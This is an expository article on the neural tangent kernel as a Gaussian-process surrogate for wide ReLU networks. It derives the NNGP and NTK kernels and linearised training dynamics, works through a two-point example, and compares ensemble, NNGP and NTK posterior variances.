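# The neural tangent kernel as a Gaussian-process surrogate for wide neural networks, and where it fails for ReLU networks

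## What are a Gaussian process, a wide network and a tangent kernel?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that describes how a neural network's predictions change during training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps that reduce the error on the training data. A step that corrects the prediction at one input also shifts the predictions at others, and the kernel measures how strongly each pair of inputs is coupled. This coupling changes during training in an ordinary network but hardly changes in a very wide one, which has many units in each layer (the next section derives why). Training a very wide network therefore amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. The same regression formula gives the average prediction of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, so the Gaussian process can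 serve as a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the network's output.

Replacing a wide network with a kernel or Gaussian process is attractive partly for theoretical reasons. A network's training error is a highly non-convex function of its parameters, so an optimiser might in principle get stuck in many places. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes how the tangent kernel replaces this with a convex problem, so that theorists can study a wide network's accuracy on new data through kernel regression, a much older subject. A Gaussian process also gives its predictions in closed form, with a variance for each one, whereas a trained network returns only the prediction. On MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, found that the uncertainty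 of a Gaussian process built from an infinitely wide network correlated strongly with the errors of trained finite networks. The Gaussian process is not always faster, because the closed form requires the inverse of a matrix with one row per training example. In the experiments of Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, computing and inverting that matrix was the bottleneck, and training the network took much less computation.

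### Kernels and Gaussian process regression

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook, define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, every finite subset of which has a joint Gaussian distribution. In regression, these variables are the values f(x) of an unknown function at every possible input x. A mean function and a kernel completely determine the process. The mean function is the best guess at f(x) before any data arrive, and the kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common kernel is exp(−½‖x − x′‖²), which is close to 1 for nearby inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so functions drawn from the process look smooth.

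A kernel is also an inner product of features. In a linear model f(x) = φ(x)·w, φ(x) is a fixed list of features of the input. If the weights w are independent standard Gaussians, the function values are jointly Gaussian with covariance k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Bayesian linear regression on these features is therefore equivalent to Gaussian process regression with kernel k. The tangent kernel comes from a particular choice of features.

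Suppose the training data are n inputs X = (x₁, …, xₙ) with targets y, and each target equals the function value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². With a prior mean of zero, conditioning on the data gives a Gaussian distribution for f at any new input x, with

mean(x) = k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

Here k(X, X) is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between the new input x and each training input, k(X, x) is its transpose, and I is the identity matrix. In the first formula, the inverse matrix turns the targets into one coefficient per training example, accounting for the overlapping information in neighbouring examples. Multiplying by k(x, X) then sums these coefficients, weighting each by the kernel value between its example and x. In the second formula, the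 posterior variance is the prior variance k(x, x) minus the reduction due to the data. For a fixed kernel and noise level, this variance depends on where the training inputs lie but not on the targets y.

Suppose there is one training example with target 2, every input has prior variance 1, the new input has covariance 0.8 with the training input, and the noise variance σ² is 0.25. The posterior mean at the new input is 0.8 × 2 / 1.25 = 1.28, and the posterior variance is 1 − 0.64 / 1.25 ≈ 0.49. A new input with covariance 0 keeps its prior mean of 0 and prior variance of 1. With no noise, the posterior mean equals the target at every training input, and the variance there is zero. If the prior mean is a function μ rather than zero, the first formula applies to y − μ(X), and μ(x) is added to the result.

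### A wide ReLU network before training

A fully connected network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the output of the one before by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every entry. The activation here is ReLU, max(0, z), which passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The depth L is the number of hidden layers and the width m is the number of units in each. Write d for the dimension of the input, θ for the list of all p weights and biases, and f(x, θ) for the output, a single number. In what theorists call the NTK parametrisation, the layers compute

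h¹ = (1/√d) W¹x + b¹

hˡ⁺¹ = (1/√m) Wˡ⁺¹ ReLU(hˡ) + bˡ⁺¹, for l = 1, …, L

and the output f is the last of these, hᴸ⁺¹. Before training, a random number generator draws every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ_w², and every bias from one with variance σ_b².

The factor 1/√m is needed because each unit adds up m random terms, and the variance of that sum would otherwise grow in proportion to the width m. The standard parametrisation, which most practitioners use, leaves the factor out of the formula and draws the weights with variance σ_w²/m instead. The distribution of untrained functions is the same either way. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) points out that training can differ, because gradient descent acts on the weights themselves, and the two schemes put the weights on different scales.

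The random sums also make the untrained network a Gaussian process. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions is close to Gaussian, and the values at several inputs are close to jointly Gaussian. In the limit of infinite width the outputs form a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance

K(x, x′) = lim E[f(x, θ₀) f(x′, θ₀)] as m → ∞

where θ₀ is the random initial draw and E is the average over such draws. This K is the NNGP kernel, short for neural network Gaussian process. Lee and colleagues compute it one layer at a time. The first layer gives K¹(x, x′) = σ_w² x·x′/d + σ_b², and each further layer gives

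Kˡ⁺¹(x, x′) = σ_w² E[ReLU(u) ReLU(v)] + σ_b²

where u and v are Gaussian with the variances and covariance that Kˡ assigns to x and x′. For ReLU the expectation has an exact formula, and for other activations a numerical integral over two variables does the job. Putting K into the regression formulas gives the predictions of exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network. Gradient descent plays no part in that calculation.

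### The Jacobian and the tangent kernel

To bring in training, consider how the output responds to a small change in the parameters. The Jacobian J(x, θ) is the row of p partial derivatives of f(x, θ), one per parameter. For n inputs the rows stack into an n × p matrix. Near the initial parameters, calculus gives the first-order expansion

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + J(x, θ₀)(θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is a linear model in θ but a nonlinear function of x. Its features are the derivatives in J(x, θ₀), which the random initialisation fixes.

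Now take one gradient step, with learning rate η, on half the sum of squared errors. The parameters change by −η Σᵢ J(xᵢ, θ)ᵀ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ). Substituting this change into the expansion, taken around the current θ, shows what happens to the prediction at any input x:

change in f(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ J(x, θ) J(xᵢ, θ)ᵀ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)

Each training error moves the prediction at x by an amount proportional to the inner product of two Jacobian rows. That inner product is the empirical NTK,

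Θ̂(x, x′) = J(x, θ) J(x′, θ)ᵀ

The product in the other order, JᵀJ, is a p × p matrix closely tied to Fisher information, which a later section takes up.

A network with one hidden layer and no biases shows what the kernel contains. Let f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x), with every entry of a and w drawn from a standard Gaussian and the factor 1/√d left out for simplicity. Differentiating with respect to the output weights aⱼ and the hidden weights wⱼ and multiplying out gives

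Θ̂(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x) ReLU(wⱼ·x′) + (x·x′) (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ² 1[wⱼ·x > 0 and wⱼ·x′ > 0]

where 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The output weights contribute the first sum and the hidden weights the second. Both are averages over m random units, so both settle to fixed values as m grows, and the first settles to the NNGP kernel K. For inputs of length 1 at an angle α, the exact ReLU formulas that Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, use for this purpose give

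K = [sin α + (π − α) cos α] / 2π

Θ = K + (π − α) cos α / 2π

For two identical inputs, K is ½ and Θ is 1. For inputs 60 degrees apart, K and Θ are about 61 and 47 per cent of their respective peaks. The two kernels therefore give the same pair of inputs different relative similarities, which leads to different predictions from the same data.

The unhatted Θ is the limit NTK. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the empirical NTK of a randomly initialised network converges to it as the hidden layers widen. The limit is not random. It depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variances of the initial parameters. In a deep network it follows a recursion that starts from Θ¹ = K¹:

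Θˡ⁺¹(x, x′) = Kˡ⁺¹(x, x′) + σ_w² Θˡ(x, x′) E[ReLU′(u) ReLU′(v)]

where ReLU′ is the derivative, 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and u and v are as before. Jacot and colleagues read the first term as the learning done by the last layer and the second as the learning done by all the layers below it. If an experimenter freezes everything except the last layer, the second term drops out and the tangent kernel is simply K. The two kernels otherwise answer different questions. K describes how the outputs of untrained networks vary together from one random initialisation to the next, while Θ determines how gradient descent moves the outputs of a given network.

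The choice of parametrisation matters more for Θ than for K. Without the factor 1/√m, the derivative with respect to an output weight is ReLU(wⱼ·x), and the first average above becomes a sum that grows in proportion to m. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (2020) identifies this divergence as the defect of the naive standard limit. It also criticises the NTK parametrisation for losing features of real networks, including the relative speed at which weights and biases learn. The usual fix is to shrink the learning rate as the network widens. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that training in the NTK parametrisation with learning rate η exactly matches training in the standard one with rate η/m for the weights above the first layer, η/d for the first layer's weights and η for the biases. If all parameters instead use the rate η/m, as in the 2019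 proof by Lee and colleagues, the first layer and the biases contribute nothing to the limit kernel, as if they had never been trained. Two papers that refer to "the NTK" of the same architecture may therefore be using different kernels.

### Where the ideas came from

Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, showed that a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian output weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. Williams soon derived explicit kernels for particular activation functions in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, and in 2017 Lee and colleagues extended the correspondence to deep networks. These results concern Bayesian networks, which average over many settings of the weights. Grosse (2021) remarks in the lecture slides *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization* that training networks this way would be a radical departure from ordinary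 practice. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues analyzed training by gradient descent. They introduced the tangent kernel and proved that, for smooth activation functions, it stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. A year later Lee and colleagues restated this result in terms of the parameters, showing that a sufficiently wide network stays close to its own first-order expansion throughout training.

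## Why does training a very wide network become regression with a fixed kernel?

The tangent kernel depends on the current parameters, so it could change at every training step. Jacot and colleagues and Lee and colleagues proved that it hardly changes in a very wide network. Their proofs start from an equation for how the predictions change during training. If the kernel is constant, that equation is linear and has an exact solution.

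### From parameters to predictions

Take half the sum of squared errors on the n training examples, ½‖f(X, θ) − y‖², and let the gradient steps become infinitely small and frequent. This idealisation, gradient flow, replaces the sequence of steps with a differential equation. Write θ_t for the parameters at time t and f_t for the function that the network computes at that moment. Then

dθ_t/dt = −η J(X, θ_t)ᵀ (f_t(X) − y)

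By the chain rule, the prediction at any input x changes at the rate J(x, θ_t) dθ_t/dt. Substituting the equation above gives

df_t(x)/dt = −η Θ̂_t(x, X) (f_t(X) − y)

where Θ̂_t is the empirical NTK at θ_t. The parameters now enter only through the kernel. Nothing in this derivation is approximate, and it holds for a network of any width. It also shows that the training error never rises. If r is the vector of training errors f_t(X) − y, then ½‖r‖² changes at the rate −η rᵀ Θ̂_t(X, X) r, and a matrix of inner products cannot make that positive. What prevents an exact solution is that Θ̂_t changes along with the parameters.

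### Why the kernel hardly moves

In the network with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x), the derivative of the output with respect to any single weight carries the factor 1/√m. Gradient flow moves each weight in proportion to that derivative, so over a fixed training time a weight moves by an amount of order 1/√m. At width m = 10,000 that is roughly 0.01, compared with a typical initial value of about 1.

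The output still changes by an amount of order 1. Each of the m units contributes a change of order 1/m, the product of a derivative and a weight movement that are both of order 1/√m. These contributions add up because training moves every weight to reduce the same errors. The change in the kernel, however, vanishes as the network widens. The kernel is an average over the units, and each term changes by about 1/√m, so the average changes by no more than that.

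The same calculation works in deeper networks. A matrix between two hidden layers has m² weights, each with a derivative of order 1/m and a movement of order 1/m, so their total effect on the output is again of order 1. Lee and colleagues checked these rates by training ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√m in the first and last matrices and as 1/m in the middle ones. The change in the kernel stayed below a 1/√m trend and was closer to 1/m.

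Jacot and colleagues remark that as width grows, the change in each hidden unit's activation also shrinks, but the collective change stays significant, which allows the lower layers to learn. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud (2025) reports experiments in which the deviations of individual hidden units vanished with width, but the norm of all of them together did not.

This estimate assumes a fixed training time, and extending it to convergence runs into a circularity. The parameters stay near their starting point θ₀ if the errors shrink quickly, which happens if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays away from zero, but that is guaranteed only while the parameters stay near θ₀. Lee and colleagues resolve this by showing that, in a wide enough network, every parameter setting within a certain radius of θ₀ has a kernel matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is at least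 λ_min/3, where λ_min > 0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the limit kernel matrix Θ(X, X). As long as the parameters remain inside that radius, the training error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηλ_min t/3). The speed of the parameters is proportional to the error, so the total distance they travel is the integral of a decaying exponential. This integral is finite and smaller than the radius, so the parameters never leave the region where the eigenvalue bound holds.

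With probability close to 1 over the initialisation, the network's output then stays within a constant times 1/√m of the output of its first-order expansion, at all times and at both training and test inputs. The bound on the kernel's drift is proportional to the size of the initial error and to 1/λ_min, so harder targets and nearly singular kernel matrices require more width.

Both proofs assume that the activation function has a derivative without jumps, which rules out ReLU, whose derivative jumps from 0 to 1. Sutherland's lecture notes *Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) bound the gap between a one-hidden-layer network and its first-order expansion when only the hidden weights move, by a total distance B. For a smooth activation, the gap is at most proportional to B²/√m. The corresponding bound for ReLU shrinks only as m^(−1/6), so a millionfold increase in width reduces it tenfold.

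Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, isolate the mechanism in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m units, where only the hidden biases train. The kernel between two inputs is proportional to the fraction of units active on both, so it can change only when a unit switches on or off. Each bias moves by at most about 1/√m, so a unit can switch only if its input to the ReLU started within about that distance of zero. Only a fraction of about 1/√m of the units start that close. As the width grows, the bound allows more units to switch, but they make up a smaller fraction of the total, so the bound on the kernel's change shrinks as 1/√m. For ReLU networks in which every layer trains, Arora, Du and colleagues, in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved the equivalence with kernel regression directly, at large but finite width.

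### Solving the equation

Once the constant Θ replaces Θ̂_t, the equation on the training inputs is linear, and its solution is

f_t(X) − y = e^(−ηΘ(X, X)t) (f₀(X) − y)

The matrix exponential is easiest to understand using the eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ of Θ(X, X), with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the training set. The part of the error along vᵢ shrinks by the factor e^(−ηλᵢt), independently of the other parts, so it takes a time of about 1/(ηλᵢ) to learn.

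These times can differ widely. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate the limit kernel, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The leading pattern is almost a constant function, so the network learns the overall level of the targets about 42 times as fast as anything that distinguishes one digit from another. The researchers then trained networks whose initial error lay entirely along the second pattern. In theory, such a network should move in a straight line towards its target. In the experiment, wider networks strayed less from that line. Narrow networks converged faster than wide ones, probably because their kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

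Stopping at time t leaves patterns with eigenvalues below about 1/(ηt) mostly unlearned. Jacot and colleagues give this as a reason to stop early, since the slow patterns tend to be the noisy ones. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove added noise, produce novel images long before they start to reproduce their training set. Training on many noisy copies of each image splits the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix into a group of large ones, which correspond to the overall structure of the data, and a group of small ones, which correspond to the noise specific to each copy. The model therefore learns the structure first and memorises much later. The researchers also found this split in finite networks whose kernels had changed considerably during training.

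At an arbitrary input x, the solution is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘ(X, X)t)) (y − f₀(X))

As t grows the exponential disappears, provided that λ_min is positive, and

f_∞(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)]

The part with y is kernel regression. It equals the posterior mean from the previous section with kernel Θ, prior mean zero and no noise. The part in square brackets is the initial function f₀ minus what kernel regression would predict from f₀'s values at the training inputs. It is zero at every training input but remains elsewhere, however long training lasts. Since f₀ averages to zero over random initialisations, kernel regression gives the average prediction of many networks, while any one network deviates from it.

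A wide network has far more parameters than training examples, so infinitely many parameter settings fit the data, and the formula corresponds to one of them. In the linearised model, gradient flow can only change the parameters by linear combinations of the rows of J(X, θ₀), so it converges to the setting closest to θ₀ among those that fit the data exactly.

### The ReLU kernel in closed form

Written in terms of u, the cosine of the angle between two inputs of length 1, the previous section's limit kernel for one hidden layer is

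Θ(u) = [√(1 − u²) + 2u(π − arccos u)] / 2π

Simple geometry explains what each of the two layers of weights contributes.

Only the part of a random weight vector w that lies in the plane of x and x′ matters, and its direction in that plane is uniform. The unit is active on x when w points within 90 degrees of x, which is a half circle of directions. The half circles for x and x′ overlap in an arc of length π − arccos u. The probability that the unit is active on both inputs is therefore (π − arccos u)/2π. The hidden weights contribute the inner product u times this probability:

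u(π − arccos u) / 2π

The output weights contribute the rest of Θ(u), which is the NNGP kernel K. The table gives both parts at several angles.

| Angle between inputs | Output weights | Hidden weights | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 45° | 0.378 | 0.265 | 0.643 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |
| 120° | 0.054 | −0.083 | −0.029 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 90 degrees the hidden weights contribute nothing, because a change to wⱼ along x does not affect wⱼ·x′. At 120 degrees their contribution is negative and outweighs that of the output weights, so raising the prediction at one input slightly lowers it at the other. Opposite inputs never activate the same unit, so they have no influence on each other.

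The previous section's recursion for deeper networks repeats this calculation layer by layer. By the chain rule, a parameter below the top hidden layer affects the output through every unit j of that layer, and unit j scales the effect by aⱼ ReLU′(hⱼ)/√m, where hⱼ is the unit's input and aⱼ its output weight. Multiplying two such derivatives gives a sum over pairs of units. The terms for pairs of different units vanish in the limit because the kernel between the outputs of two different units tends to zero. The remaining terms average to the kernel of the network below times the probability that a unit is active on both inputs. The top layer's own weights add the NNGP kernel. Arora and colleagues write the result as a sum with one term per weight matrix, where each term is the similarity of the signals entering that matrix multiplied by one activation probability for every hidden layer above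 it.

### An example with two training points

Suppose the training inputs x₁ and x₂ are orthogonal unit vectors with labels 1 and 0. The test input lies halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each. Suppose also that the initial function is zero.

The kernel matrix has Θ(1) = 1 on the diagonal and Θ(0) = 1/2π = 0.159 off it. For the test input, u = 0.7071 and π − arccos u = 2.3562, so

Θ(u) = (0.7071 + 2 × 0.7071 × 2.3562) / 6.2832 = 0.643

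Multiplying the inverse of the kernel matrix by the labels gives a coefficient of 1/(1 − 0.159²) = 1.026 for x₁ and −0.159 × 1.026 = −0.163 for x₂. The coefficient for x₂ is negative because the example labelled 1 on its own would raise the prediction at x₂ to 0.163, and the true label there is 0. The prediction at the test input is

0.643 × (1.026 − 0.163) = 0.555

In this example, the kernel matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), up to scale, with eigenvalues 1.159 and 0.841, so the network learns the sum of the two labels faster than their difference. The test input is equally similar to both training inputs, so its prediction depends only on the sum and equals 0.555 × (1 − e^(−1.159ηt)). At ηt = 1, the predictions are 0.627 at x₁, 0.059 at x₂ and 0.381 at the test input.

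Despite the symmetry, the prediction is not exactly one half, because kernel regression does not average labels. If both labels were 1, the prediction in the middle would be 1.109. The prediction also depends on which layers train. It is 0.573 when only the output weights train and 0.530 when only the hidden weights train. Adding a second hidden layer, again with standard Gaussian weights, changes the kernel values to 0.75 on the diagonal, 0.171 between the training inputs and 0.446 to the test input, and the prediction drops to 0.484. Multiplying a whole kernel by a constant changes the speed of training but none of these limits.

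### What each assumption does

Large width makes the kernel at initialisation nearly the same for every random draw of the weights, and keeps it nearly constant during training. The theorems differ in how the width grows. Jacot and colleagues widen the hidden layers to infinity one after another, while Lee and colleagues widen them all together. Arora and colleagues give a sufficient finite width, which is polynomial in quantities including the number of training examples, the depth and 1/λ_min. All three results keep the dataset fixed as the network grows. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearised version increased with the number of training examples, and that more width could offset this.

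With the factor 1/√m in front of the sum, small movements of the individual units are enough to change the output appreciably. If the factor is 1/m instead, and the learning rate grows to compensate, each unit has to move by an amount of order 1 to do this, and the kernel changes as well. Theorists call this the mean-field limit, and it has a different theory. In the standard parametrisation, a learning rate proportional to 1/m serves the same purpose as the factor 1/√m.

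When the learning rate is small, a continuous flow approximates the training steps well. In the linearised model with a finite rate η, each step multiplies the error along vᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ, and training diverges if η exceeds 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues require η to be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), the rate at which the slowest-shrinking pattern shrinks as quickly as possible. This threshold is 1 in the two-point example. Their theorem does not cover networks that train at larger rates.

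When training fully converges, the time-dependent solution becomes plain kernel regression. This requires a positive λ_min, which Jacot and colleagues proved for distinct inputs of length 1 in networks with biases and a non-polynomial activation such as ReLU. It also requires enough time to fit the pattern with the smallest eigenvalue. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 targets from a Gaussian process with a tangent kernel, trained ReLU networks of width 10,000 on two thirds of them, and compared the test error with that of kernel regression. The root mean squared error was 0.207 for one hidden layer and 0.192 for two, against 0.063 for the matching kernels. They conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice. But they trained the networks for a fixed 3,000 or 6,000 passes through the data at a learning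 rate of 0.002, so training may not have finished, and the regression formula leaves out the random function each network started from. Comparing the networks with the finite-time solution would have shown whether the gap came from unfinished training or a real failure of the kernel.

To get kernel regression from a single network, one also has to remove the initial function f₀. Arora and colleagues multiply the network's output by a small constant, and Sutherland mentions symmetric initialisations that make f₀ exactly zero. Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, object to constants that shrink as the dataset grows. They argue that if the parameters barely move, the output stays near its tiny initial value and never reaches the labels. They overlook that many small movements in a wide network add up to a large change in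 the output, so the objection seems to matter only if the width grows too slowly as the constant shrinks. Their own remedy, which keeps f₀ in the formulas as above, avoids the problem.

Squared error makes the equation linear, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is f_t(X) − y. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the outputs first pass through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities. The linearised model still describes wide networks, but its equation has no closed-form solution, so Lee and colleagues solve it numerically. Training also has no finite endpoint to compare with kernel regression, because some outputs keep growing as long as training continues. If the network and its linearised version have already diverged when that growth begins, the gap becomes much larger late in training.

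## In what sense are a trained network's predictions those of a Gaussian process?

The previous section derived the function f_∞ that a very wide network reaches when it trains to convergence on squared error. Write q(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ for the row of n numbers that gives the weight of each training label in the prediction at x. The result then reads

f_∞(x) = q(x) y + f₀(x) − q(x) f₀(X)

The kernel, the inputs and the labels are fixed, so the only random quantity on the right is the initial function f₀. At infinite width f₀ is a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance K, the NNGP kernel. Linear combinations of jointly Gaussian values are jointly Gaussian, so f_∞ is a draw from a Gaussian process too.

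The Gaussian process describes the distribution of predictions across networks trained on the same data with the same procedure but from different random initial weights. A single trained network is one draw from this distribution and has no error bar. Practitioners sample from the distribution when they build a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately on the same data from different initial weights, and use the spread of the networks' predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

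### Three distributions from two kernels

Two Bayesian posteriors look much like this distribution and often share its name. In the formulas below the labels carry no noise.

The **NNGP posterior** starts from a Gaussian process with covariance K and conditions it on the data:

mean(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

variance(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)

It is the result of exact Bayesian inference over all the weights of an infinitely wide network.

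The **ensemble distribution** is the one that gradient descent produces over random initialisations. Its mean and variance follow from the formula for f_∞:

mean(x) = q(x) y

variance(x) = K(x, x) − 2 q(x) K(X, x) + q(x) K(X, X) q(x)ᵀ

The mean depends only on Θ, but the variance depends on both kernels, because K describes the functions that training starts from and Θ determines how training changes them.

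The **NTK posterior** uses Θ as the prior covariance and conditions on the data in the usual way:

mean(x) = q(x) y

variance(x) = Θ(x, x) − q(x) Θ(X, x)

The Gaussian-process posterior with the neural tangent kernel as its prior covariance is the Bayesian posterior of the linearised network when every parameter's change from its initial value has a standard Gaussian prior. Its mean equals the mean prediction of an ensemble of trained networks, but its variance is different.

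The literature uses nearly identical names for two different distributions. Lee and colleagues use "NTK-GP" for the ensemble distribution, while He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, reserve "NTKGP" for the posterior with prior covariance Θ because they argue that a Gaussian process in machine learning implies probabilistic inference.

He and colleagues also prove that the NNGP posterior always has the smallest variance of the three, followed by the ensemble and then the NTK posterior. For both the NNGP posterior and the ensemble, the remaining variance at x is the variance of f₀(x) − c f₀(X) for some row of weights c. Conditioning picks the c that minimizes this variance, while gradient descent uses q(x), so the ensemble's variance is at least as large as the NNGP posterior's.

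The upper inequality follows from splitting Θ into two kernels. K is the last layer's contribution, and the remainder, Θ − K, comes from the earlier layers and is also a valid kernel. A draw from the prior with covariance Θ can therefore be written as f₀ plus an independent random function δ with covariance Θ − K. The NTK posterior variance is the ensemble variance plus the variance of δ(x) − q(x) δ(X), so it is at least as large as the ensemble variance.

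### The variances in the two-point example

The earlier example has orthogonal unit training inputs x₁ and x₂ with labels 1 and 0, and a test input halfway between them. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training updates both layers. To four decimals, K is 0.5 between an input and itself, 0.1592 between the two training inputs, and 0.3777 between the test input and either training input. The corresponding values of Θ are 1, 0.1592 and 0.6429.

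The test input has the same kernel value with both training inputs, so the inverse matrices enter only through the eigenvalue for the pattern (1, 1). This is 0.6592 for K and 1.1592 for Θ. Each entry of q is 0.6429/1.1592 = 0.5546, and the variances are

NNGP posterior: 0.5 − 2 × 0.3777² / 0.6592 = 0.067

Ensemble: 0.5 − 4 × 0.5546 × 0.3777 + 2 × 0.5546² × 0.6592 = 0.068

NTK posterior: 1 − 2 × 0.6429² / 1.1592 = 0.287

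The table adds a second test input, the one directly opposite the midpoint, which lies at 135 degrees to both training inputs.

| | NNGP posterior | Ensemble | NTK posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance before any data | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mean at the midpoint | 0.573 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Variance at the midpoint | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.287 |
| Variance at the opposite input | 0.498 | 0.509 | 0.993 |

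At the midpoint the ensemble variance is almost equal to the NNGP posterior variance, because the weights computed from Θ (0.555 each) are close to the best weights under K (0.573 each). The NTK posterior variance is about four times as large. Part of that gap is a difference of scale, since the prior variance is 1 under Θ but 0.5 for the untrained networks. Halving Θ would make the prior variances equal and reduce the NTK posterior variance to 0.143, still about twice the ensemble's.

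With noiseless labels, multiplying Θ by a constant leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the posterior variance by the same constant, so the size of these error bars depends on a scale chosen before training. He and colleagues prove the ordering for Θ on its natural scale, where K is one of its terms. Multiplying Θ by a factor below about 0.24 would give the NTK posterior the smaller variance at the midpoint.

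The formula for the ensemble also holds partway through training, with q(x) replaced by Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘ(X, X)t)). The variance across networks at the midpoint falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.116 at ηt = 1 and 0.068 at the end. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that the theory accurately described the variation in predictions across finite networks with different initialisations.

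### Why the ensemble is not a Bayesian posterior

Training a network is not, in general, a form of Bayesian updating. With no training data, the networks are distributed as the Gaussian process with covariance K, so that process would have to be the prior. The mean after training would then be the NNGP posterior mean, which is 0.573 at the midpoint, but the mean of the trained networks is 0.555. The two means agree for every dataset only if Θ is a constant multiple of K. Lee and colleagues mention one such case, a network without biases whose activation is the identity function, which makes the network linear in its input.

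The failure is clearer at the opposite input, where training raises the ensemble variance from 0.500 to 0.509. Conditioning a Gaussian process on data can never increase its variance anywhere. The variance rises because K and Θ have opposite signs between this input and the training inputs. K is slightly positive (0.024), so an untrained network that is too high at x₁ and x₂ also tends to be a little high at the opposite input. Θ is negative (−0.064), so the training steps that lower the function at x₁ and x₂ raise it at the opposite input, adding to the deviation from initialisation.

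Training only the last layer makes the tangent kernel equal to K, and Lee and colleagues show that the trained network is then a draw from the NNGP posterior. But the earlier layers serve only as random features.

### What the ensemble variance leaves out

The ensemble variance does not depend on the labels, since f₀ is the only source of randomness. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) separates variability due to the training procedure, chiefly the initialisation, from variability due to the particular dataset. Averaging m networks divides the procedural variance by m and leaves the data variance unchanged.

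In the two-point example, suppose each label had independent noise of variance 0.1. The prediction at the midpoint would then vary between datasets with variance 0.1 × 2 × 0.5546² ≈ 0.062, almost as large as the ensemble variance. An ensemble trained on a single dataset would not show this variation, however many networks it had.

Huang and colleagues remove the procedural part by training one extra network from the same initial weights as the main network, but with every label set to zero. Setting y = 0 in the formula for f_∞ leaves f₀(x) − q(x) f₀(X), which is the contribution of the initialisation. Subtracting the extra network's output from the main network's gives the prediction of an infinitely large ensemble with only two training runs. To capture the data part, they retrain on resampled or divided data, and they can build confidence intervals from as few as four trained networks.

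### An ensemble that samples the NTK posterior

The proof that the NTK posterior has the larger variance also contains a recipe. An ordinary network starts as f₀, with covariance K, and what it lacks is the random function δ with covariance Θ − K. He and colleagues add this function to each member of the ensemble and never train it. To construct it they draw a second, independent set of initial parameters, set the last layer's entries to zero, and call the result θ*. Then

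δ(x) = J(x, θ₀) θ*

For the network with one hidden layer, δ(x) is (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU′(wⱼ·x) (w̃ⱼ·x), where the w̃ⱼ are the new hidden weights. Its covariance is the hidden weights' part of the tangent kernel. Automatic differentiation can compute a Jacobian-vector product without storing the Jacobian, so δ adds little computation to training.

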